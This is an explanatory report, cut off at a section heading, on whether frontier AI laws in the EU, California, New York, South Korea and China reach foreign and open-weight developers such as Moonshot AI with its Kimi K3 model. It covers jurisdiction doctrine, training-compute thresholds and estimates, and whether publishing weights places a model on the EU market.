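# How frontier AI rules reach foreign and open-weight developers

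## What it means for an AI rule to reach a developer abroad

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious incidents afterwards. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive example. Each of these laws comes from a legislature with authority over one territory, but developers elsewhere can reach users there. A company in Beijing can train a model in China and have users in Lisbon without an office or staff in Europe.

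Even if European law binds that company, a European authority usually has limited means to enforce the law if the company ignores it. The gap between what the law requires and what an authority can enforce is widest for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the model.

### How a model gets to a user in another country

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model without asking its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its licence restricts their use.

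Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached other countries by all the usual routes within two weeks. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters (in effect, individual weights), more than any earlier open model. In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time, but reported that it beat the other models in its tests. K3 is therefore the kind of model that frontier rules are meant to cover.

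For the first eleven days, users could get K3 only from Moonshot, either through the Kimi app or website or by paying for the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of new input and $15 per million of output. Either way, the user's text goes to the developer's servers, which return an answer, and the weights stay with the developer. The developer has a customer relationship and can end it. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run K3 themselves.

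That changed on 27 July, when Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a hub, or website that stores models for download (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described Hugging Face as the central repository for open models and counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there. The K3 files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading them takes about three and a half hours on a gigabit connection, and afterwards the downloader needs nothing more from Moonshot.

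Few people can use 1.56 terabytes of weights at home, though. Moonshot recommends running K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. Most people who use the open version therefore probably get it from a hosting company, which downloads the weights and sells access to its own copy. Willison noted that seven such companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on release day. In *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, the Chinese reporter 李 (2026) named Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks among the foreign companies that had K3 working on their systems that day. In August the American chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) added K3 to its catalogue, with a notice that it neither developed nor owned the model.

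Copies also multiply on the hubs themselves. A mirror is a copy of the same weights offered by someone other than the developer, and it takes little effort to make. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* records someone copying the complete files of an earlier Moonshot model, including the licence, into a new repository under another name. Others go further and fine-tune the weights, meaning that they train the model a little more on their own data. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, pointed out that a fine-tuner may not know how the original developer built the model, and that the developer may not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose. Özcan and colleagues warned that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall weights after release.

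The date of an intervention therefore matters a great deal. If an authority had somehow got Moonshot to withdraw K3 on 20 July, the model would have become unavailable, but by 1 August the weights were out and the same order would have removed only one source among many. Moonshot repeated the sequence with the successor, K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights had followed an earlier release through the app and API. With a developer that works this way, a regulator has a short period before each release of weights when pressure on one company could still contain the model.

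### To prescribe, to adjudicate, to enforce

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, defines the power to prescribe as a state's authority to lay down rules, the power to adjudicate as its authority to decide cases, and the power to enforce as its authority to make people comply. A parliament prescribes when it requires every developer with local users to publish a safety report. A local court adjudicates when it finds Moonshot in breach, and an official enforces when they seize a bank account to collect the fine.

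The leading case on the limits of these powers arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French steamship Lotus collided with the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for acts aboard a French ship unless a rule of international law entitled it to. In September 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey on the president's casting vote after the judges split evenly.

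Two passages of the judgment (English text on WorldCourts) still frame the subject. In the first, the court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The court later gave the example that a warship would break international law by sending an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence after a collision. In the second, the court found no such general ban on a state applying its own laws, in its own courts, to things that happened abroad, and left states "a wide measure of discretion".

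Kamminga fully accepts that a state may not use compulsion on foreign soil unless the host state consents. But Kamminga thinks the court described states' discretion to prescribe and adjudicate too broadly, because in practice states expect a sufficient connection between the state making the rule and the conduct abroad. The judgment's age, its unusual facts and the casting vote are reasons not to rely too heavily on its wording.

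The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can ask Moonshot for documents, but it cannot send staff to Beijing to collect them unless China agrees. It is less clear whether the AI Office also needs China's permission to send a formal demand by post, since Kamminga lists even the serving of court papers among the acts that need the host state's permission.

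Turkey could try Demons in person because his ship had sailed into Istanbul. France took the prosecution to be based on an article of the penal code that applied only to foreigners arrested in Turkey. A state generally enforces its rules about conduct abroad by waiting for the person, or the person's money or goods, to come within its territory. A foreign software developer may never have a reason to go there.

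### Effects inside the territory

The Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, calls the sufficient connection that Kamminga describes a "genuine connection." Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for it. Some of them don't help a foreign regulator reach Moonshot. Nationality, for instance, lets a state govern its own citizens and companies abroad, but Moonshot is Chinese. The two that matter most are territory, where something relevant happens inside the state, and effects, where conduct abroad has substantial consequences inside it.

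The effects doctrine developed in competition law. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, a US federal court held that a state may impose liability for "conduct outside its borders that has consequences within its borders". Kamminga notes that Germany, France and the EU have since relied on the same idea in competition cases, though states do not agree on its exact contents. According to *Extraterritoriality under competition law*, only a few countries, including the United States, treat effects as a separate ground for jurisdiction, while elsewhere they can count as a degree of territorial connection. The Lotus judges took something like the second view. They reasoned that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the law treats like Turkish soil, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed on its own territory.

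Open weights fit this doctrine awkwardly. Under the US Supreme Court's test, competition law covers foreign conduct that "was meant to produce and did in fact produce" a substantial effect in the United States. A cartel has a particular market in mind, but a lab that uploads a file for the whole world does not, and could argue that it never meant to affect any one country. The reply is that anyone who publishes to everybody should expect some downloads from Europe and the United States, which seems right as far as it goes.

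Causation is the harder problem. The Lotus judges stressed that the negligent act on one ship and the deaths on the other were legally inseparable. With open weights, the harm may depend on a stranger's decision, months after the upload, to remove the safeguards and misuse the model. A rule that requires testing before release partly avoids this difficulty, because a developer who fails to test breaks it whatever anyone does afterwards. But the state must still identify the local effect that gives it jurisdiction over a lab abroad.

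If a model's mere availability in a country counted as an effect there, every country could regulate every open-weight developer at once. International law does not rule this out. Transnational Litigation Blog explains that customary international law sets no order of priority among competing states, and that the Restatement (Fourth) dropped its predecessor's view that states must weigh their own interests against those of others. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, reports that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws abroad. Tighter limits tend to come from domestic law. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

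### Territorial extension

European law often achieves a similar result by a different method. Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) distinguishes the two concepts in its title. A law is extraterritorial in Scott's sense if it imposes duties on someone who has no relevant link to the territory. In territorial extension, an event inside the territory provides that link and triggers the law, but what the law then requires depends partly on conduct abroad.

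Aviation is the standard example. The EU applied its emissions trading scheme to flights that land at or leave from European airports, and counted emissions from the whole journey. Landing in Frankfurt therefore created a duty that covered emissions over the Atlantic. US airlines challenged this and lost in the EU Court of Justice in 2011.

An AI law can likewise require anyone who supplies a model on the local market to have tested it and documented its training, even if all the testing and training took place in Beijing. The EU AI Act does this. Its obligations apply on "placing on the market", so its reach depends a good deal on whether uploading a model to a global hub counts as that.

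Critics doubt that the distinction matters much. Cedric Ryngaert, in *Whither Territoriality* (2014), argued that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it sets conditions for access to its market. A firm that wants European customers has to change what it does at home, so the rule has effects far outside Europe. Scott's defence is that the EU mostly uses the technique to push other countries towards goals they have already agreed on internationally, rather than simply to export its own standards. That defence looks weaker for frontier AI than for emissions, because there is much less international agreement. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus in 2025 on how to govern open-weight models. Scott also notes that the EU has itself complained when the United States used either technique.

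Courts, lawmakers and other governments can limit a law's reach abroad. In Google v CNIL (2019), the Court of Justice declined to hold that a person's right to have search results removed always applies worldwide, because countries balance privacy and access to information differently. The court left member states free to order worldwide removal, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* explains. EU financial laws that apply to conduct abroad usually contain "safety valves" against overreach, according to Scott's companion article, *The new EU “extraterritoriality”*. Other governments can also pass blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to comply with a foreign law. Kamminga says the United States eventually suspended enforcement of its 1996 law on trade in property that Cuba had expropriated, after protests and blocking statutes. China could also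 use a blocking statute to forbid its AI companies to comply with foreign AI rules.

### Four test developers

The answers depend heavily on what a developer actually does, so it helps to fix four cases, one real and three hypothetical.

Developer A is Moonshot, which sells access and also publishes weights. Its app users and paying API customers are an easy connection to find, and even its open weights bring business ties. Moonshot licenses K3 free of charge to "any person", but a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months generally needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. A foreign authority can therefore threaten some of Moonshot's revenue and contracts, though the company is in Beijing and the weights are already public. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that US officials reacted to K3 by floating measures ranging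 from emergency economic powers to a ban in government systems.

Developer B is a lab abroad that only uploads weights to a global hub, under a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model with few conditions. B has no app, API or customers, and no office or staff in the regulating territory. The only activity there is other people downloading the model and hosting companies using their copies. B is the hard case because a state can plausibly claim the power to make rules for it, at least on the basis of the model's local effects, but B has almost nothing within the state's borders to seize or switch off.

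Developer C does what B does, except that its licence denies permission to anyone in the regulating territory. C can say that it never supplied that market and that it said so publicly. The files will probably still reach the territory unless the hub blocks downloads by country, and even then a mirror may not block anyone. Licence terms are generally a weak barrier. For example, Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use although Meta's licence prohibited it. The dispute over C is whether excluding the territory in the licence is enough to end C's connection to it when people there use the model anyway.

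Developer D is an anonymous group that releases weights by peer-to-peer file sharing, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another without a central server. No company is behind the model, and no hub can take it down. The rule that binds B in theory also binds D, and a court could declare D in breach, but nobody would know where to send the judgment. To act, an authority would have to start with the people and companies in its own territory that hold a copy.

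## Checking whether a law covers a foreign developer

Whether a law covers Moonshot, or any of the three hypothetical developers, mostly depends on a few words near the start of the statute. Some of those words state the connecting factor, the fact that ties a foreign developer to the law, such as supplying the local market or having local users. Others set a minimum size, because frontier rules apply only to large models. Legislators usually measure size by the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The laws write these counts as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

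### The European Union

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. It therefore doesn't matter where the company has its office or where it trained the model. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Whether the Act covers a foreign provider depends mostly on whether it has placed the model on the market, which roughly means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act list downloads, APIs and cloud services as ways of doing this.

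The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which doesn't count even at 10^24 operations because it does one narrow job. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk, a category for the most capable models that brings duties to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact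 match those of the most advanced models. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A separate provision, Article 2(1)(c), covers companies outside the EU when people in the Union use the output of their AI system. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firm commentary, legislators wanted to stop companies from escaping the Act by running a system abroad and importing the results. The provision concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot. It could cover Moonshot's Kimi app, but weights posted on a hub are a model without an application around them.

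Someone in Europe who fine-tunes a foreign model doesn't usually take over the developer's duties. The European Commission treats them as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then their duties cover only the modification. Very few companies could use that much compute to modify K3.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first frontier safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning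 and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The law has no clause on territory, so on a literal reading, a lab in Hangzhou that has trained such a model is a frontier developer even if it has never had a Californian user.

The law's text clearly covers open weights. A developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and deploying includes giving outsiders a model they can run, alter or copy, as uploading weights to a hub does. The law makes an exception for sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. That might help a lab that gives a few researchers early access, but it is unlikely to help one that releases its weights to everyone.

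The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small lab inside a big technology group counts as large. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

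SB 53's definition of a frontier developer requires that the same person trained the model and used, or intends to use, the 10^26 operations. An American company that downloads foreign weights, fine-tunes them with little compute and sells access therefore isn't a frontier developer. If SB 53 doesn't reach the foreign lab either, nobody has to meet the law's requirements for that model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of these definitions but adds a territorial clause. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The thresholds match California's, at 10^26 operations and $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New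 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked on 10 November 2026, still shows an effective date of 1 January 2027.

Under this clause, coverage depends on where the model is, regardless of where the developer is. If a hosting company runs Developer B's model on servers in Buffalo, the model is operating in New York even though B has done nothing there. Hugging Face also has its headquarters in New York City, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who uploads to it deploys "in part" in the state. That argument seems weaker to the extent that the files are stored on servers elsewhere. Another part of the law is narrower and depends on the developer's own acts. It forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts.

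New York's definition of a person includes any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". This would cover Developer D, the anonymous group, but not a laboratory that a foreign government runs directly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, from its coverage. A lab that gets much of its model's ability by imitating a stronger model can easily stay under 10^26 operations.

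### How far a US state can reach

California's law has no territorial clause, but it still may not apply everywhere, because courts in both California and New York start from a presumption that their legislature meant to regulate conduct at home. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the state's unfair competition law did not cover overtime that employees worked in other states, because nothing in the law showed that the legislature intended it to. New York's highest court relied on a similar presumption in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), when it refused to apply the state's antitrust law to an alleged conspiracy among reinsurers in London.

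The presumption alone doesn't settle whether SB 53 covers B, because a court must still decide where the relevant conduct happens. B trained its model abroad and uploaded it from there, which helps B. But the transparency duty applies to making the model available to third parties, and some of them are in California when they download it. No court has decided the question, but a court seems most likely to read SB 53 as covering models offered to people in California, wherever the developer trained them. The act's instruction that courts construe it liberally supports that reading.

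The federal Constitution sets a second limit. It gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. For years, opponents of state technology laws argued that it also voided any state law whose practical effect was to control conduct outside the state.

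The Supreme Court rejected that version in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so the law in effect regulated barns in Iowa and North Carolina. All nine justices agreed that such effects don't make a law void by themselves, but they split five to four on whether the farmers' case could continue. Most still thought a court may sometimes weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The Court distinguished an older case, *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which Illinois had tried to block share purchases between people who might have no connection with the state.

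An AI transparency law looks much more like the pork law than the Illinois one if it concerns models available in the state. New York's clause writes this link into the statute, and MultiState suggests that it could protect the RAISE Act from a Commerce Clause challenge. California would need a court to read such a link into its law.

New York's RAISE Act may have a different legal problem because it exempts research at accredited universities "in New York State", so Columbia is exempt while Stanford and Tsinghua are not. *Ross* left fully intact the rule against discrimination, which prohibits treating local institutions better than outside ones. This would matter only if a university trained a model above 10^26 operations.

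*Ross* may not be the closest precedent for a Chinese developer, since the case concerned trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Court held that states must take extra care with foreign commerce, where the country needs to speak with one voice. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer still. California had required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors with claims. The Court struck down the law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, and a Chinese lab could raise the same objection if a president reached an agreement with Beijing on frontier models. Without such an agreement, the objection is much weaker.

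Congress can pre-empt state AI laws at any time, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration tried to use a budget bill to block state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate passed the bill without that clause (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). Even if a state law is valid, a court needs personal jurisdiction over the developer to enforce it.

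### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has the broadest test for covering foreign developers of the laws in force. Article 4(1) applies the effects doctrine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes it as covering acts "conducted abroad that impact South Korea's domestic market" or its users. The forum notes that this may reach further than the European test, because a developer apparently needn't place anything on the Korean market and an indirect impact could be enough.

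Other words in the act narrow its scope. It regulates an "AI business operator", which Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry. B could argue that giving away files isn't a business. But the definition also covers organisations and individuals, and a lab that publishes models to attract investors or staff would have trouble making that argument.

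The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act that resemble frontier rules elsewhere apply only to "high-performance AI". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations. Eichen adds that a system must also represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. A system must meet all three conditions, so these duties would not apply to a model with 10^26 operations that has fallen behind the frontier. The developer that trained the model carries the duties, but a company that substantially modifies it may take them on. Keeping at least a third of the parameters, for example, can count towards a substantial modification, so Korea's law can make a domestic company responsible much more readily than California's can.

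The Korean rules are also still changing. The science ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes fines. Park argues that the ministry used its rulemaking to narrow the act's protection from everyone AI affects to mainly users. Park also reports that the presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments. Large foreign operators must appoint a domestic agent.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public inside China. They do not cover labs that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures set no compute threshold, and Özcan and colleagues note that they apply to both open and closed models. The provider of a foreign open-weight model is therefore whoever runs it for users in China.

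When a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the national internet regulator to have the relevant bodies take "technical and other necessary measures", which in practice lets it have the service blocked. China thus claims jurisdiction over a foreign service only when it enters the country, and it enforces its rules at its own border without trying to make foreign labs test their models.

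### The bills in Congress

No federal statute sets these duties yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Whether they would cover a foreign publisher of weights depends on definitions that can change before any of them passes, but the type of duty already matters.

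Congress can state expressly whether a law covers developers abroad. Without such a clause, courts would follow *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked whether the conduct that a statute focuses on took place in the United States. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An upload to an American hub is arguably a release in the United States, so B would probably need approval, at least on paper. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would be much harder to apply to B because its offices and training are all abroad. The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and a court might look at where the injury happened to decide whether that duty applies. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so covering B would have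 less effect.

| Law | Connecting factor | Size threshold | Open weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | About 10^23 for general-purpose models; 10^25 or designation for systemic risk | Covered, with an exemption from some duties below systemic risk | In force; Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | None stated; courts would probably require a link to California | Above 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publishing weights counts as deploying | In force |
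| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users | 10^26, state of the art and wide impact, for frontier duties | Original developer responsible; a substantial modifier may be too | In force; one-year grace period on fines |
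| China generative AI measures | Service to the public in China | None | Whoever runs the service is responsible | In force |
| US federal proposals | Depends on final definitions | Depends on final definitions | Release could trigger approval under the MONITOR Act | Not law |

### Estimating the compute

Applying the table's 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds requires knowing how much computation a model's training took. The developer knows this, but a foreign authority often has to estimate it. For open-weight models, it can do so more accurately than one might expect.

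The European Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model's layers to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. If the developer runs through the same data several times, D includes the tokens from every pass.

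The Commission states the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large open models are instead mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. For these, P should be the active parameters, the ones that a single token uses. According to Moonshot's technical report (2025), Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 with active parameters, well under the European threshold, but 9 × 10^25 with total parameters, which is over that threshold and almost at California's.

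For a model with 100 billion active parameters, each training token takes about 6 × 10^11 operations. Training passes 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 170 trillion.

If the developer publishes neither number but the weights are public, an engineer can work out the number of active parameters, P, in an afternoon. The files include a configuration that lists the size of each layer and how many experts each token uses. The token count can't be worked out from the files, so the authority has to estimate a range from other developers' training runs. The Commission's worked examples, all small models of around a billion parameters, used between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. If the model with 100 billion active parameters fell in that range, its compute would be between 2 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25. It may or may not cross the European threshold, but even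 the high end is less than a quarter of 10^26.

An authority can also check a developer's compute claims against its hardware. The Commission's other formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Its example for an NVIDIA H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% use. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 23 days to reach 10^25 and 234 days to reach 10^26. An authority that learns from company filings or press reports how many chips a lab has can therefore rule out some claims. For example, a lab with 2,000 such chips would have needed more than three years to reach 10^26. For a closed model, whose files outsiders cannot inspect, this may be the only check available.

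The token formula usually gives a minimum, because the Commission also counts reinforcement learning and generating non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. California's definition includes reinforcement learning too, and recent models use a lot of compute for it. But the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a larger model that the developer distilled. Two models with the same abilities can therefore have very different official totals, and an outsider can't tell from testing which total is higher. Even providers' own estimates need only be accurate to within 30%.

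The European Commission can designate a model without proving how much compute was used to train it. It can ask the provider for information and, if it gets no answer, rely on the model's capabilities, which it can test itself once the weights are public. An estimate near the compute threshold is a bigger problem for California's attorney general, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone and a court would want evidence that a Chinese lab crossed 10^26 operations. The California Legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

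### Developers A and B

Moonshot (Developer A) meets the connecting factor of almost every law in the table through its app and API alone. For the EU, the open question is whether K3 used enough training compute to be classified as a model with systemic risk. If K3 activates the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters as K2 did, it has about 90 billion active parameters, though its configuration file would show the actual number. Its training would then pass 10^25 FLOP at about 19 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 was trained on, so K3 probably meets the threshold even before counting reinforcement learning.

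On the same assumption, reaching 10^26 would take about 190 trillion tokens. So it is quite possible that K3, which alarmed officials in Washington, is not a frontier model under California or New York law, and that Korea's frontier duties don't apply to it either. Heavy reinforcement learning or a lot of synthetic data could change that. Korea's other rules apply to Moonshot at any size. A company that offers a generative AI product to Korean users must tell them that it uses generative AI and label the output.

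Developer B only uploads weights, so its only link with the EU is that people there download the model. If that counts as placing the model on the market, B is a provider, and above 10^25 FLOP of training compute its open licence doesn't exempt it from any obligations. The California and New York statutes, as worded, cover B if its model passes 10^26 FLOP. In California, coverage is still subject to the presumption about conduct abroad. In New York, it depends on whether a model running on an unrelated party's server in the state counts as "operating" there. Korean law covers B if publishing weights is a business and has a real effect on Korean users, but the labelling duties fall on the hosting company instead. China's measures don't cover B, since it offers no service to the Chinese public.

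Even where the state laws cover B, the attorneys general can seek penalties only from a large frontier developer. B has no sales, so they cannot seek penalties from it unless it belongs to a corporate group with more than $500 million in revenue, because the group's revenue counts as B's.

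## Deciding whether publishing weights places a model on the EU market

The EU AI Act binds Developer B, the lab that only uploads weights, if the upload places its model on the EU market. Whether it does depends on three definitions in *Article 3*. The July 2026 omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed other definitions in the article but not these.

To be a provider under Article 3(3), a developer must place the model on the market "under its own name or trademark". Under Article 3(9) and (10), it does so only if it supplies the model on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity".

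A Chinese company that sells API access to French customers plainly meets all of these conditions. B operates from abroad, gives its model away and earns nothing, so it can dispute at least the last two.

Most of the test's wording comes from EU product law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs official checks on goods such as toys and machinery, defines the same terms in almost the same words. The European Commission explains them in its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, and in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models it asks readers to follow that handbook. This helps with parts of the test, but products are normally physical goods shipped to a buyer, and weights are files that anyone can copy.

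### Supplying a model

Supply is the easiest condition to meet. Under the Blue Guide, it requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right, which can be free. Publishing weights on a public hub offers a copy to anyone who wants one. Recital 97 of the Act, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market. The Commission's own examples include uploading a model to a public "catalogue, hub, or repository", handing over a physical copy and installing the model on a customer's computers.

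The Commission takes the view that if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by another, such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, even though the repository stores the files and sends them to downloaders. This follows from Article 3(3), since the repository's operator neither developed the model nor had it developed. If several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them, though the Commission would look at each case separately.

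Only the first supply counts as placing on the market. The Blue Guide applies this to each physical item, so each toy must meet the rules in force on the day it first reaches the market. The Commission's examples instead treat a model as a single item that its developer places on the market once, however many copies people make. Moonshot opened K3 through its app and API on 16 July 2026. If either was available in the EU that day, Moonshot placed K3 on the EU market then, and uploading the weights eleven days later did not affect whether the Act applied.

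Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. According to the law firm commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (Freshfields, 2025), the Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its life unless another company significantly modifies it. The version of K2 that Moonshot published in September 2025 may therefore keep the July date and the 2027 deadline.

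### What counts as the Union market

Suppose that B uploads its weights to Hugging Face from Seoul, writes the documentation in English and never mentions Europe. Within a week, people in Sweden and Italy have downloaded the files. Has B supplied the Union market if it made the weights available worldwide and some Europeans chose to download them?

The Commission's example about hubs covers an upload "for direct download on the Union market". Because that wording already places the upload on the Union market, the example doesn't settle whether publishing weights on a hub does so, though people often read it that way. Nearly all of the Commission's examples include the same phrase about the Union market, so they show which methods of supply count but not when a supply is on that market.

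The Act's treatment of open-source models is better evidence for a broad reading. Foreign providers must normally appoint a representative in the EU, but the Act exempts those that release a model under an open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk. That exemption would have little purpose if free releases from abroad usually fell outside the Act. Recital 104 explains that publishing the weights does not excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model from the Act's obligations. These provisions don't prove that every free release from abroad places a model on the EU market, because lawmakers could have had in mind only releases aimed at Europeans.

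While lawmakers were negotiating the EU AI Act, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and other open-source organisations asked them to clarify that publishing AI components in public repositories does not subject developers to its requirements. The final text gives open-source developers substantial relief, but most of it does not cover general-purpose models. Recital 89 spares people who publish free components, "other than general-purpose AI models", from certain duties towards companies that build on them. The open-source exclusion in Article 2 applies only to AI systems.

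Another argument for treating B as the provider is that otherwise usually nobody would be responsible for documenting or testing the unmodified weights. When a Chinese manufacturer sends toys to Europe, product law also places duties on the importer. The AI Act has importers and distributors too, but only for AI systems, and Freshfields confirms that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. The Court of Justice tends to interpret laws in light of their purpose, and it would probably be reluctant to leave nobody responsible.

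### The case for requiring targeting

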